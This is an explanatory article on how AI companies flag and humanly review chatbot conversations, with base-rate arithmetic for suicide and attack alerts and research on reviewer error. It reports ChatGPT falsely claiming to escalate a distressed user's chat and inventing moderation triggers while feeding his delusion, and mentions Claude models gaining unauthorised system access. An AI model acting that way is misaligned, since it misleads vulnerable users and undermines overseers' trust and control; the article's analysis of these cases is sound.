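# Human review of flagged AI conversations: reliability, privacy and harm to reviewers

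## How a flagged conversation reaches a human reviewer

Companies that run AI chatbots use software to scan users' messages. When the software finds something that may be harmful, it flags the conversation or the account. A human reviewer reads some of the flagged conversations and can dismiss the flag, close the account, have a relative alerted or escalate the case for possible referral to the police. Social networks have long moderated posts in a similar way, but most chatbot users, unlike people posting on a social network, assume that nobody else is reading.

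The main providers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Microsoft, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) is the fullest public description of the process. It is a company's account of its own work and has no figures, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI intends the system to work than of how well it works.

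### Safety review, quality review and agent transcripts

Safety review starts with a flag and ends with a decision about a user. People at AI companies also read conversations for other reasons, and users often confuse this with safety review.

In quality review, people read ordinary chats to judge how well the model answered. Google says, in a privacy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, that reviewers, some of them employed by outside contractors, assess whether Gemini's responses were "low-quality, inaccurate, or harmful". A reviewer may therefore read a chat about a skin rash even though nobody suspects the user of anything. Google does not separate quality review from safety work in what it tells users. Its privacy information for Gemini, updated in October 2026, lists purposes ranging from developing new services to protecting the public, then states that human reviewers see some of the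 data Google collects "for these purposes". Users cannot tell from this why a person might read a given chat. Google advises them not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

The remaining kind of review covers AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, when a lab uses them on its own systems. The transcript of each task records the commands the agent ran and the text it produced, and reviewers read it to check the model's own conduct. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) now links to a notice about three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company is analysing these incidents in depth. Reviewers of such transcripts have no customer to ban or relative to call, and the labs have published little about who these reviewers are.

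### Detection

Suppose a ChatGPT user writes about a former manager on three evenings. The messages are angry on the first evening. On the second, the user asks how to find out which days someone works late, and on the third, the user mentions a new rifle.

OpenAI says it looks for cases like this with classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and "other monitoring systems", and that it applies them to users' behaviour as well as their words. A classifier is a model that scores text for one category of harm and flags text that scores above a set threshold. The categories OpenAI scored included harassment, self-harm, sexual content involving minors and violence, according to its report to the European Union for 2024. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude, either by giving it special instructions or by training it further for the task, and runs several at once on the same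 conversation, each to detect a different harm.

A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers. That makes it slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier, but better suited to assessing a long conversation. OpenAI does not explain how it divides the work between the two. A natural arrangement would be to scan everything with small classifiers and use reasoning models to recheck whatever the classifiers flag.

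Hash-matching checks uploaded files. Software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of an image and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the method against child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI gets part of its list from Thorn, an organisation that builds technology for child protection. The method finds only images that somebody has already catalogued. A blocklist is an even cruder tool, a fixed list of items that the provider does not allow, such as words or web addresses.

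People can also raise flags. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company acts on reports from users and notices from outside the company. When it thinks it appropriate, it tells the person who complained whether it took action.

Fingerprints and word lists would not flag the user with the rifle. A classifier that scored each message separately might also flag nothing on any of the three evenings, since people complain about managers, ask about working hours and buy rifles every day. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks show only in a pattern across a long conversation, or across several. Anthropic has described one technique for finding such patterns, called hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each interaction, and the summaries are then checked together for problems at the level of the account. Anthropic says it uses the technique for cyber misuse and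 for monitoring Claude's ability to operate a computer, and does not mention threats of violence.

### Missed cases and false alarms

A classifier can flag a harmless conversation (a false positive), such as a novelist writing threats in a character's voice, or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). Lowering the score needed to trigger a flag catches more real threats but also flags more harmless conversations. OpenAI acknowledged false negatives in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). ChatGPT had shown users content that the company meant to block, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the material was, and OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds.

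The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all conversations where the harm is present. Very few conversations involve a planned shooting, so even a classifier that wrongly flags only a tiny fraction of harmless conversations can flag more harmless ones than dangerous ones. This is the practical reason to have a person read the flagged chat before anyone bans the user or calls the police. OpenAI gives a similar reason, that automated systems may pick up a signal of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

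### Between the flag and the reader

Many flags never reach a person because software handles them automatically. OpenAI automatically blocks responses that its classifiers identify as breaking the model's safety training. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing text that tells the model how to behave, or stop the model from responding.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ on whether a flag for suicide risk can send a conversation to a human reviewer. Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm describes an automated system that detects possible suicidal thoughts and shows a banner with helplines for the user's region. The banner can also appear when someone is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend. The protocol does not include human review of chats flagged by this system. Staff assess cases that reach them in other ways, such as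 through a user's report. At OpenAI, a person may read a conversation flagged for suicide risk, which can lead to a message to a parent or friend.

Meta appears to have published no comparable description of its human review, but outsiders can observe its automatic blocking. In May and June 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four chatbots with the same harmful request, and Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start. Such a block protects against that one request but doesn't show whether anyone at Meta later looks at the account.

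Flags that need a person wait in a review queue. Sorting the queue by urgency is called triage, and it determines which conversations people read within minutes and which they never read. OpenAI has said little about this stage. In August 2025 it mentioned "specialized pipelines" for users who were planning to harm others, and in April 2026 it wrote that reviewers can "deprioritize" a case as low risk. Its only stated target time is to review alerts about suicide risk in under an hour.

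OpenAI's public figures don't include the length of the review queue, the number of reviewers or the share of flags that anyone reads. *Trust & transparency* gives counts for January to June 2026 of government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests, and of reports about child abuse. It gives no counts of flags, conversations that staff read, or cases that OpenAI refers to the police on its own initiative.

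### Reading in context, and escalation

Suppose the user's third evening trips a classifier and the case reaches the front of the queue. According to OpenAI, the reviewer is trained in the company's policies and works inside a secure system with limited access to information about the user. OpenAI wants the reviewer to consider the rifle message together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer ought to clear the novelist at this stage if earlier messages discuss chapters and an editor.

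The reviewer then has to decide whether the activity breaks OpenAI's rules, whether the user may carry out an act of violence, and whether someone else should look at the case more closely. The first two questions are separate because a crude joke about a bombing can break the rules even if the user poses no danger, and a dangerous user may ask ChatGPT for nothing that the rules forbid.

Passing a case to a more senior or specialised reviewer is called escalation. OpenAI escalates only a limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators then rate the overall risk against structured criteria, which the company has not published. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

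That standard had changed since the previous summer. In August 2025 OpenAI described a small team with the authority to ban accounts, and said that it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, after the controversy over its decision not to call the police about a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had changed "may refer" to "notify". It also now called its criteria flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Over three evenings, the user with the rifle mentioned a possible target and a possible weapon but never stated an intent to attack, so a reviewer who insisted on an explicit plan would probably let the case go. Flexible criteria should catch more real attackers, but should also lead to more police visits to people who were never going to do anything.

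Other providers give less detail about this stage or describe a different part of it. Microsoft says in its 2025 documentation for businesses that build on OpenAI's models through Azure that authorised employees may read flagged prompts and answers and "confirm or correct" the automatic classification. They work on secured computers, and a team manager must approve each request for access. Microsoft exempts customers from this review if it has approved them for what it calls modified abuse monitoring.

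Investigators' account of an arrest fills in some of what Anthropic's policies omit. According to Constantin (2026), in *You are never truly anonymous*, investigators in Florida wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content, that a woman's messages went to a human review team because they were so severe, and that this team told law enforcement. The sequence matches OpenAI's, but the account comes from outside Anthropic. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold. OpenAI has partly explained who decides, and has described its threshold only in general terms.

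### Outcomes and appeals

OpenAI's published pages, taken together, allow for the following results.

| Outcome | What OpenAI does | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Closes the flag, or moves it down the queue as low risk | OpenAI describes no notice to the user |
| Warning | Tells the user about the possible violation and its consequences | The user |
| Restriction | Limits access to a product, or stops the user from sharing certain content | The user, if OpenAI sends a notice |
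| Ban | Disables the account, may ban the person's other accounts and tries to stop new ones | The user, if OpenAI sends a notice |
| Notice to a parent | Alerts the parent linked to a teenager's account to possible acute distress, without giving access to the chats | The parent |
| Notice to a trusted contact | Tells an adult whom the user chose beforehand that self-harm came up, without a transcript | The user and the contact |
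| Referral | Reports a threat to other people | The police |

A single case can have more than one of these outcomes, such as a ban and a referral. When OpenAI described its process in August 2025, it said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. The April 2026 description likewise ties police notification to the risk of harm to others.

A user who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can write to the company or contact its support staff. OpenAI "may reassess" the case in light of any new information, and reverses the measure if the appeal succeeds. It warns that people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by submitting plainly unfounded notices, may face action themselves.

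According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one ban in 29 was appealed, and about 11 per cent of appeals succeeded. Anthropic banned some 63,000 accounts a day, so software almost certainly made most of these decisions without a human reader. The bans also cover much more than dangerous conversations, since Anthropic bans people for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude from a country it does not serve.

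The 11 per cent is a poor guide to how often the company is wrong. Someone who runs a thousand fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent user may move to another chatbot instead. Appeals also don't reveal real threats that reviewers wrongly dismissed, because nobody appeals against a dismissal. The company can restore a banned account, but it cannot undo a message to a parent or a visit from the police.

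### When a chatbot claims to have filed a report

None of the steps above depends on the chatbot's own statements about them, which can be false. In 2025, over some 300 hours and more than a million words, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics on which the fate of the world depended. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that Brooks wanted to alert OpenAI when he began to doubt this. ChatGPT falsely told him that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and later that the chat had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

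Brooks asked for proof. In a reply quoted by Futurism, ChatGPT claimed that phrases such as "report yourself" or "I'm in distress" automatically set off a critical moderation flag. It had made this up. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety, studied the full conversation and found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether the chatbot had gained a new ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Wilkins explains in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT could neither start a human review nor see into the flagging system.

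A language model writes text that fits the conversation, and when a distressed user demands a report, a sentence confirming the report is a likely continuation. Unless the developer has connected the model to a reporting tool, that sentence does not trigger a report. The classifiers run separately from the model. Anthropic tells users that Claude's crisis banner, for example, comes from a separate detection system and not from Claude. A chatbot's denial is therefore no more reliable than its confirmation, because the model has no information about whether the chat has been flagged.

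Brooks also wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and enclosing excerpts. Adler says the replies were mostly generic, with advice on personalisation settings, and nobody escalated the case to the safety team. He also says OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but had not connected their output to the rest of its safety process. Even if it had, it is unclear where the case would have gone, because the human review OpenAI described in August 2025 was for people planning to harm others, and Brooks instead had a delusion about mathematics. OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the model handles distress. Brooks has sued OpenAI, and his case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California.

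Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to give a real warning of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if a user has named a trusted contact and the detector flags what they write about self-harm, the user first sees a message that OpenAI may notify that person. A human reviewer then reads the conversation and decides whether to send the notice. The real warning and the invented one could look much alike to a user in distress, but the real one can appear only if the user has named a contact in the settings and that contact has accepted.

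## Suicide-risk alerts in ChatGPT and the arithmetic of rare events

ChatGPT can alert someone outside OpenAI when a user seems to be at risk of suicide. Parents of teenage users have been able to get these alerts since September 2025, and since May 2026 adult users have been able to nominate a friend or relative to receive them. In both cases, software flags a conversation and a human reviewer reads it before OpenAI sends anything. Only a small share of users are suicidal in any given week, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Most flags may be false alarms, and a reviewer who removes them will also dismiss some real cases.

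### Alerts to parents

A parent can get alerts only if both the parent and the teenager have agreed to link their accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) described the original process. When software detected possible signs that a teenager was thinking about self-harm, a small team of specially trained people would review the situation. If they saw "signs of acute distress", OpenAI would contact the parent by email, text message and push notification. The company expected some false alarms but thought it better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

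OpenAI's help page for parents, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, now lists two triggers for alerts besides self-harm: behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating, and the closure of a teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence. Trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before an alert goes out. For account closures, OpenAI says only that the review process may differ.

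The alert includes the type of concern and where to find support, but nothing the teenager wrote. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts. If the teenager unlinks them, OpenAI tells the parent.

### Alerts to a trusted contact

An adult user can name one other adult as a trusted contact in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept. When OpenAI launched the feature, the trigger for an alert was talk of self-harm that suggested a serious safety concern. OpenAI's later help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, refers to suicide instead. That is narrower, since many people who injure themselves don't intend to die, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed the system or only the wording.

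When ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, it also suggests ways for the user to reach out first. According to the help page, a conversation goes to human review only if the user has received this warning. OpenAI does not describe an equivalent review for adults who have not named a contact.

The reviewer only has to decide whether the conversation "may indicate" a serious safety concern, so they can approve an alert without concluding that the user is suicidal. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, but that doesn't include the time the software takes to detect the problem, which could be much longer if the signs build up slowly.

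The contact then gets a brief message with the user's name, saying that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be serious and asking the contact to get in touch. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask plainly about suicide, since research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts, and to call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. In effect, OpenAI leaves the real assessment to someone who knows the user but has not seen the chat.

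Few users may know that the feature exists. An NPR reporter had never seen it mentioned in ChatGPT, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then opened an account, and the sign-up process did not mention it. When she asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It also said that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations.

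### Why OpenAI did not call the police about self-harm

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private" nature of ChatGPT conversations. The company did not elaborate, but the practical worry is that someone who confides suicidal thoughts, and has threatened nobody else, may stop confiding if the police could come to their home.

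A month later OpenAI qualified this for teenagers. It said it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. On its current help page for parents, OpenAI describes no such procedure and tells parents to call the emergency services themselves.

For adults, the change since 2025 is the trusted contact feature. According to its help page, OpenAI may also share related information with the authorities when the law requires it or safety makes it necessary. OpenAI could therefore call the police in an extreme case, but it does not appear to have announced a general policy of reporting suicidal users.

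### How many users show signs of suicide risk

The best available figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first estimate came to about 1.2 million people a week (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025).

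To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to the features of such conversations, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and looked for matching conversations in real ChatGPT traffic. It called the result an initial analysis that might change substantially. It did not publish the counting system's error rates, and even small error rates can greatly distort an estimate of something this rare. Suppose the system catches 90% of real cases. If it also wrongly counts one in a thousand other users, the true share is under 0.06%, and the published estimate is nearly three times too high. If it wrongly counts no one but misses half the real cases, the true share is 0.3%.

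The estimate is also based only on what people wrote to ChatGPT, so it leaves out anyone who is planning suicide but gives no sign of it in their messages.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate, and NPR was still relying on this one in September 2026. But the number of weekly users has grown since the estimate was made. It had passed 900 million by February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and a billion by September, according to a company figure cited in *ChatGPT for Teens*, an outside assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute. If the share has stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week now show explicit signs.

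### From error rates to precision

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. It depends on three quantities:

- the base rate *p*, the share of users who are really at risk;
- the sensitivity *s*, the share of those users whom the system flags;
- the false-positive rate *f*, the share of all other users whom the system wrongly flags.

Among *N* users, *N* × *p* are at risk, and the system flags *N* × *p* × *s* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *p*) users are not at risk, and the system wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags makes *N* cancel out:

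precision = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When *p* is tiny, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so most flags are correct only if *f* is less than about *p* × *s*. With a base rate of 0.15% and a sensitivity of 90%, the system would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 0.135% of harmless users. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its estimate, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

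### A worked example for suicide risk

OpenAI's estimate implies that 1,500 of every million users are at risk. If the software had an assumed sensitivity of 90% and an assumed false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag 1,350 of those users and 9,985 of the other 998,500. About 12% of the 11,335 flagged users would be at risk.

Suppose that a person reads every flagged conversation, recognises 80% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless ones. The reviewer passes on 1,080 real cases and about 999 harmless ones, so precision rises to 52%. But the software and the reviewer together miss 420 of the 1,500 people at risk. The software didn't flag 150 of them, and the reviewer dismissed the other 270.

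OpenAI has not published its reviewers' error rates. In its 2025 study, clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether a user was in danger.

Reading the 11,335 flags at five minutes each would take about 945 hours, a full working week for 24 people. For a billion users, the same error rates would produce 11.3 million flags a week and require more than 23,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI calls its review team small, so its software must flag far fewer people than this example assumes, or its staff must read flags for only a small part of the user base, such as teenagers with a linked parent and adults with a trusted contact, or probably both.

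### The same calculation for planned attacks

Planned attacks are far rarer than suicidal thoughts. This example assumes that one user in a million is planning an attack and that the software's false-positive rate is 0.01%, much lower than before. Among 100 million users, the software flags 90 of the 100 people planning an attack, along with about 10,000 who are not, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. The table adds the same reviewer as before.

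| Assumed case | Real cases flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk, 1 million users, software only | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 of 1,500 |
| Suicide risk, after a reviewer | 1,080 | 999 | 52% | 420 of 1,500 |
| Planned attacks, 100 million users, software only | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 of 100 |
| Planned attacks, after a reviewer | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% | 28 of 100 |

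A provider can send the cases still flagged to more reviewers. Each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged case is real by its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. The software multiplies them by 9,000 (90% divided by 0.01%), which turns odds of 1 to a million into about 1 to 111. A reviewer multiplies them by 8 (80% divided by 10%), which gives about 1 to 14. A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise precision to about 37%, and a third to about 82%. But if all three have to agree, the software and reviewers together would catch only 46 of the 100 planned attacks. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely when they all read the same text.

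OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is roughly one for every five million weekly users. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of the referrals concerned a real plan. The company intends to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

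### Messages, conversations and users

The examples so far count users. A classifier may score single messages instead, and its error rate per message can be much lower than its error rate per user. Suppose a typical user sends 50 messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. If the errors are independent, about 5% of harmless users will have at least one message flagged that week. To wrongly flag only 1% of these users, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 0.02% of their messages. Scoring whole conversations falls between scoring messages and scoring users, because each user has fewer conversations than messages and each conversation gives the classifier more context.

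The chance of detecting someone at risk also grows with each message that shows signs of it. If a person sends five such messages and the classifier has a 40% chance of catching each one, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one.

False flags also accumulate over time. A system that wrongly flags a random 1% of harmless users each week will wrongly flag about 40% of them at least once within a year. In practice the share would be lower, because the same people would set it off repeatedly.

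A provider can reduce false alarms by waiting for a second signal. Suppose the software from the suicide example has to flag the same user on two separate days before anything happens. If its errors on the two days are unrelated, it catches 1,215 of the 1,500 people at risk and wrongly flags only about 100 others, a precision of 92%. The software alone then catches more of the people at risk than the human reviewer did, and with higher precision.

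Errors on different days are usually related. A novelist writing about a suicidal character on Monday will probably still be doing so on Tuesday. If half of the wrongly flagged users trigger a second alert, precision drops to about 20%. Waiting for a second alert also delays help for someone whose crisis begins and ends on the first day.

### Carrying context from one chat to the next

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", which let ChatGPT connect signals from separate chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user says on Monday that they want to die and asks on Thursday about doses of a medicine,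 a note from Monday can change how ChatGPT answers the second question.

OpenAI tested the change on simulated high-risk conversations. Across separate conversations, safe responses increased by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The company did not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often responses were safe before or after the change. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could affect later conversations until the note expires.

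The summaries guide ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether they also affect which conversations it flags, or whether human reviewers can read them.

### An outside test of the parental alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, tested whether parents get alerts. Its testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each one to a parent account. They posed as four teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, although one teenager asked how to cut herself more deeply and another asked for a plan to end her life.

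The institute did get alerts from two accounts used for longer tests. It sent the first account, in the name of a 13-year-old, 990 prompts over several weeks before OpenAI launched its teenage version of ChatGPT in August 2026. Two alerts arrived, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The institute sent the second account 450 prompts after the launch and again got two alerts, both within an hour of the testing on those topics. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation that triggered it. The institute concluded that the system seems to respond to an account's accumulated history rather than the severity of a single disclosure.

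That would fit the arithmetic, since relying on repeated signals is an easy way to reduce false alarms. But OpenAI has not confirmed that the system works this way, and it disputes the test. The company told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that alerts take several hours to become active after the accounts are linked, and that the testers had not waited long enough. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours OpenAI had specified to it.

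It did not say how many. But even a few would be informative. If three accounts had been linked for long enough, a system that catches 90% of such cases would miss all three only about once in a thousand tests. The result doesn't show where the process failed. The software may have flagged nothing, or it may have flagged the chats and a reviewer decided they read like a script. The test also can't provide a false-positive rate, because every invented teenager was in crisis.

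The institute also points out that AI mental health apps for teenagers, given the same kind of disclosure, reached a parent by phone within 15 minutes. Those apps have an easier task. If 10% of an app's users were at risk, the software from the suicide example would have a precision of 91% instead of 12%, with the same error rates. The app could phone parents straight away and would usually be right. This explains why a general chatbot can't simply copy the apps, but it doesn't excuse an alert that takes three days.

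### Wrong alerts and missed cases

In the suicide example, the reviewer prevents wrong alerts about roughly 9,000 users but also dismisses 270 people who are really at risk. That is about 33 wrong alerts avoided for each real case missed. Leaving aside the downsides of reading the conversations, the reviewer does more good than harm only if missing a real case is less than about 33 times as bad as sending a wrong alert.

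OpenAI has two reasons to hesitate before dropping the reviewer and sending every flag straight to the user's contact, even though a missed case may end in a death and a wrong alert in an awkward phone call. A contact who has had several false alarms may ignore the next message. And missing a case does harm only to the extent that an alert would have helped, which nobody has measured. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. She doubted that a chatbot could get them past that belief and persuade them to reach out.

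The case for alerts is strongest when nobody else knows that the user is suicidal. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She died in 2024, before either kind of alert existed. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly but attributed this to her job search. They might have learned from an alert how serious it was. But under the present rules, she would have had to name one of them in her settings beforehand, which someone hiding her distress from her family may not do.

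The balance is different for teenagers, because a correct alert can still do harm. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and the testers' messages included a warning that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Even a reviewer who judged the suicide risk perfectly would have had to decide whether to tell him. Adults can avoid this problem by choosing a contact they trust, but a teenager's alerts go to whichever parent or guardian has linked accounts.

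A wrong alert can also do more harm when its recipient has more power. A friend can call and find that nothing is wrong, but police officers may force their way in. A precision of 12% might be acceptable for texting a friend but not for sending the police, so OpenAI's reluctance to report self-harm to the police makes sense even without considering privacy.

OpenAI could replace some of these assumptions with data by asking parents and trusted contacts, who often find out soon after an alert whether the danger was real. Their answers would let it estimate the precision of its alerts, though not the number of cases it misses. OpenAI does not appear to have published any such estimate, or even the number of alerts it has sent.

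## Experiments on how well people judge flagged cases

The suicide-risk example assumed a reviewer who recognises 80% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless ones. No published experiment seems to have measured such rates by having safety reviewers read long private conversations whose outcome the researchers knew. The evidence comes from similar work, such as reading mammograms, screening luggage, answering hospital alerts and checking AI-generated adverts.

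### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by asking volunteers to look for tools in crowded pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers have since found the effect with mammograms, pictures of skin lesions and driving hazards, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

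For a chat reviewer, the relevant prevalence is the share of conversations in the review queue that are real cases. In the worked examples this was about 12% for suicide flags and 0.9% for attack flags, close to the 10% and 1% conditions of the 2005 experiment. A reviewer might therefore miss about twice the share of real cases in the attack queue as in the suicide queue. The examples assumed the reviewer was equally accurate on both, which was probably too optimistic about planned attacks.

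Professionals can also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, keeping cancers at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but the radiologists presumably tried at least as hard in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

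A reviewer may miss more cases because real and harmless ones have become harder to tell apart, or because the reviewer now wants stronger evidence before saying yes. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two quantities. Let *s* be the share of real cases caught and *f* the false-positive rate, and let *z* convert each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve:

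discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*)

threshold: *c* = −½ × (*z*(*s*) + *z*(*f*))

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no reliable effect on how well they told targets from non-targets. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

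A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms. The reviewer in the worked examples has a *d′* of about 2.1. If the rarity of real cases lowers this reviewer's sensitivity from 80% to 70% and leaves *d′* unchanged, the false-positive rate falls from 10% to about 5.5%. In the attack example, the reviewer would pass on 63 real cases instead of 72, but only about 550 harmless ones instead of 1,000. A provider might prefer this if it was more worried about sending the police to innocent people than about missing an attacker.

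The effect can be much larger for targets that almost never appear. Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item (*The ultra-rare-item effect*, 2014). Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Chat reviewers may similarly miss rare cases within a common category. Even if violent threats are fairly common in the queue, a plan to poison a relative may appear so rarely that the reviewer isn't looking for it.

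These tasks all used pictures, but *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) used emails, which are closer to chats. Participants handled 300 messages in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox": the more attacks the software stops, the worse people become at noticing the rest. Similarly, if a provider trains its chatbot to calm most angry users, reviewers may find it harder to spot the few real attackers left in the queue. Improving the classifier's sensitivity does not cause this problem, since more real cases then reach the queue.

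### When rare cases make people see more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was threatening. When the researchers made threatening faces rarer, participants began to call more neutral faces threatening.

The last of the seven studies is closer to chat review. Participants played members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. After 96 of them, the researchers reduced the share of unethical proposals for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In an earlier version with coloured dots, the researchers told some people to keep their standard constant and paid some of them for doing so, but their standard still shifted.

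Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback largely explains why rarity makes people stricter in some experiments and looser in others. When people learn after each answer whether they were right, they mostly hear that "no" was correct, and they say no more often. Without feedback, a long run of "no" answers may make them doubt their standard and widen it. The pattern is weaker in visual search, where removing feedback usually reduces the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

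Chat reviewers probably get little feedback. If they dismiss a conversation and hear nothing more, they may never learn whether the user was harmless or did harm that went unreported. Experiments without feedback are therefore the better guide, and they suggest that a reviewer who has read weeks of harmless chats could begin to treat ordinary anger as a threat. But occasional feedback, such as a publicised miss or a complaint about a needless police visit, could shift a whole team's threshold for judging a chat to be a threat.

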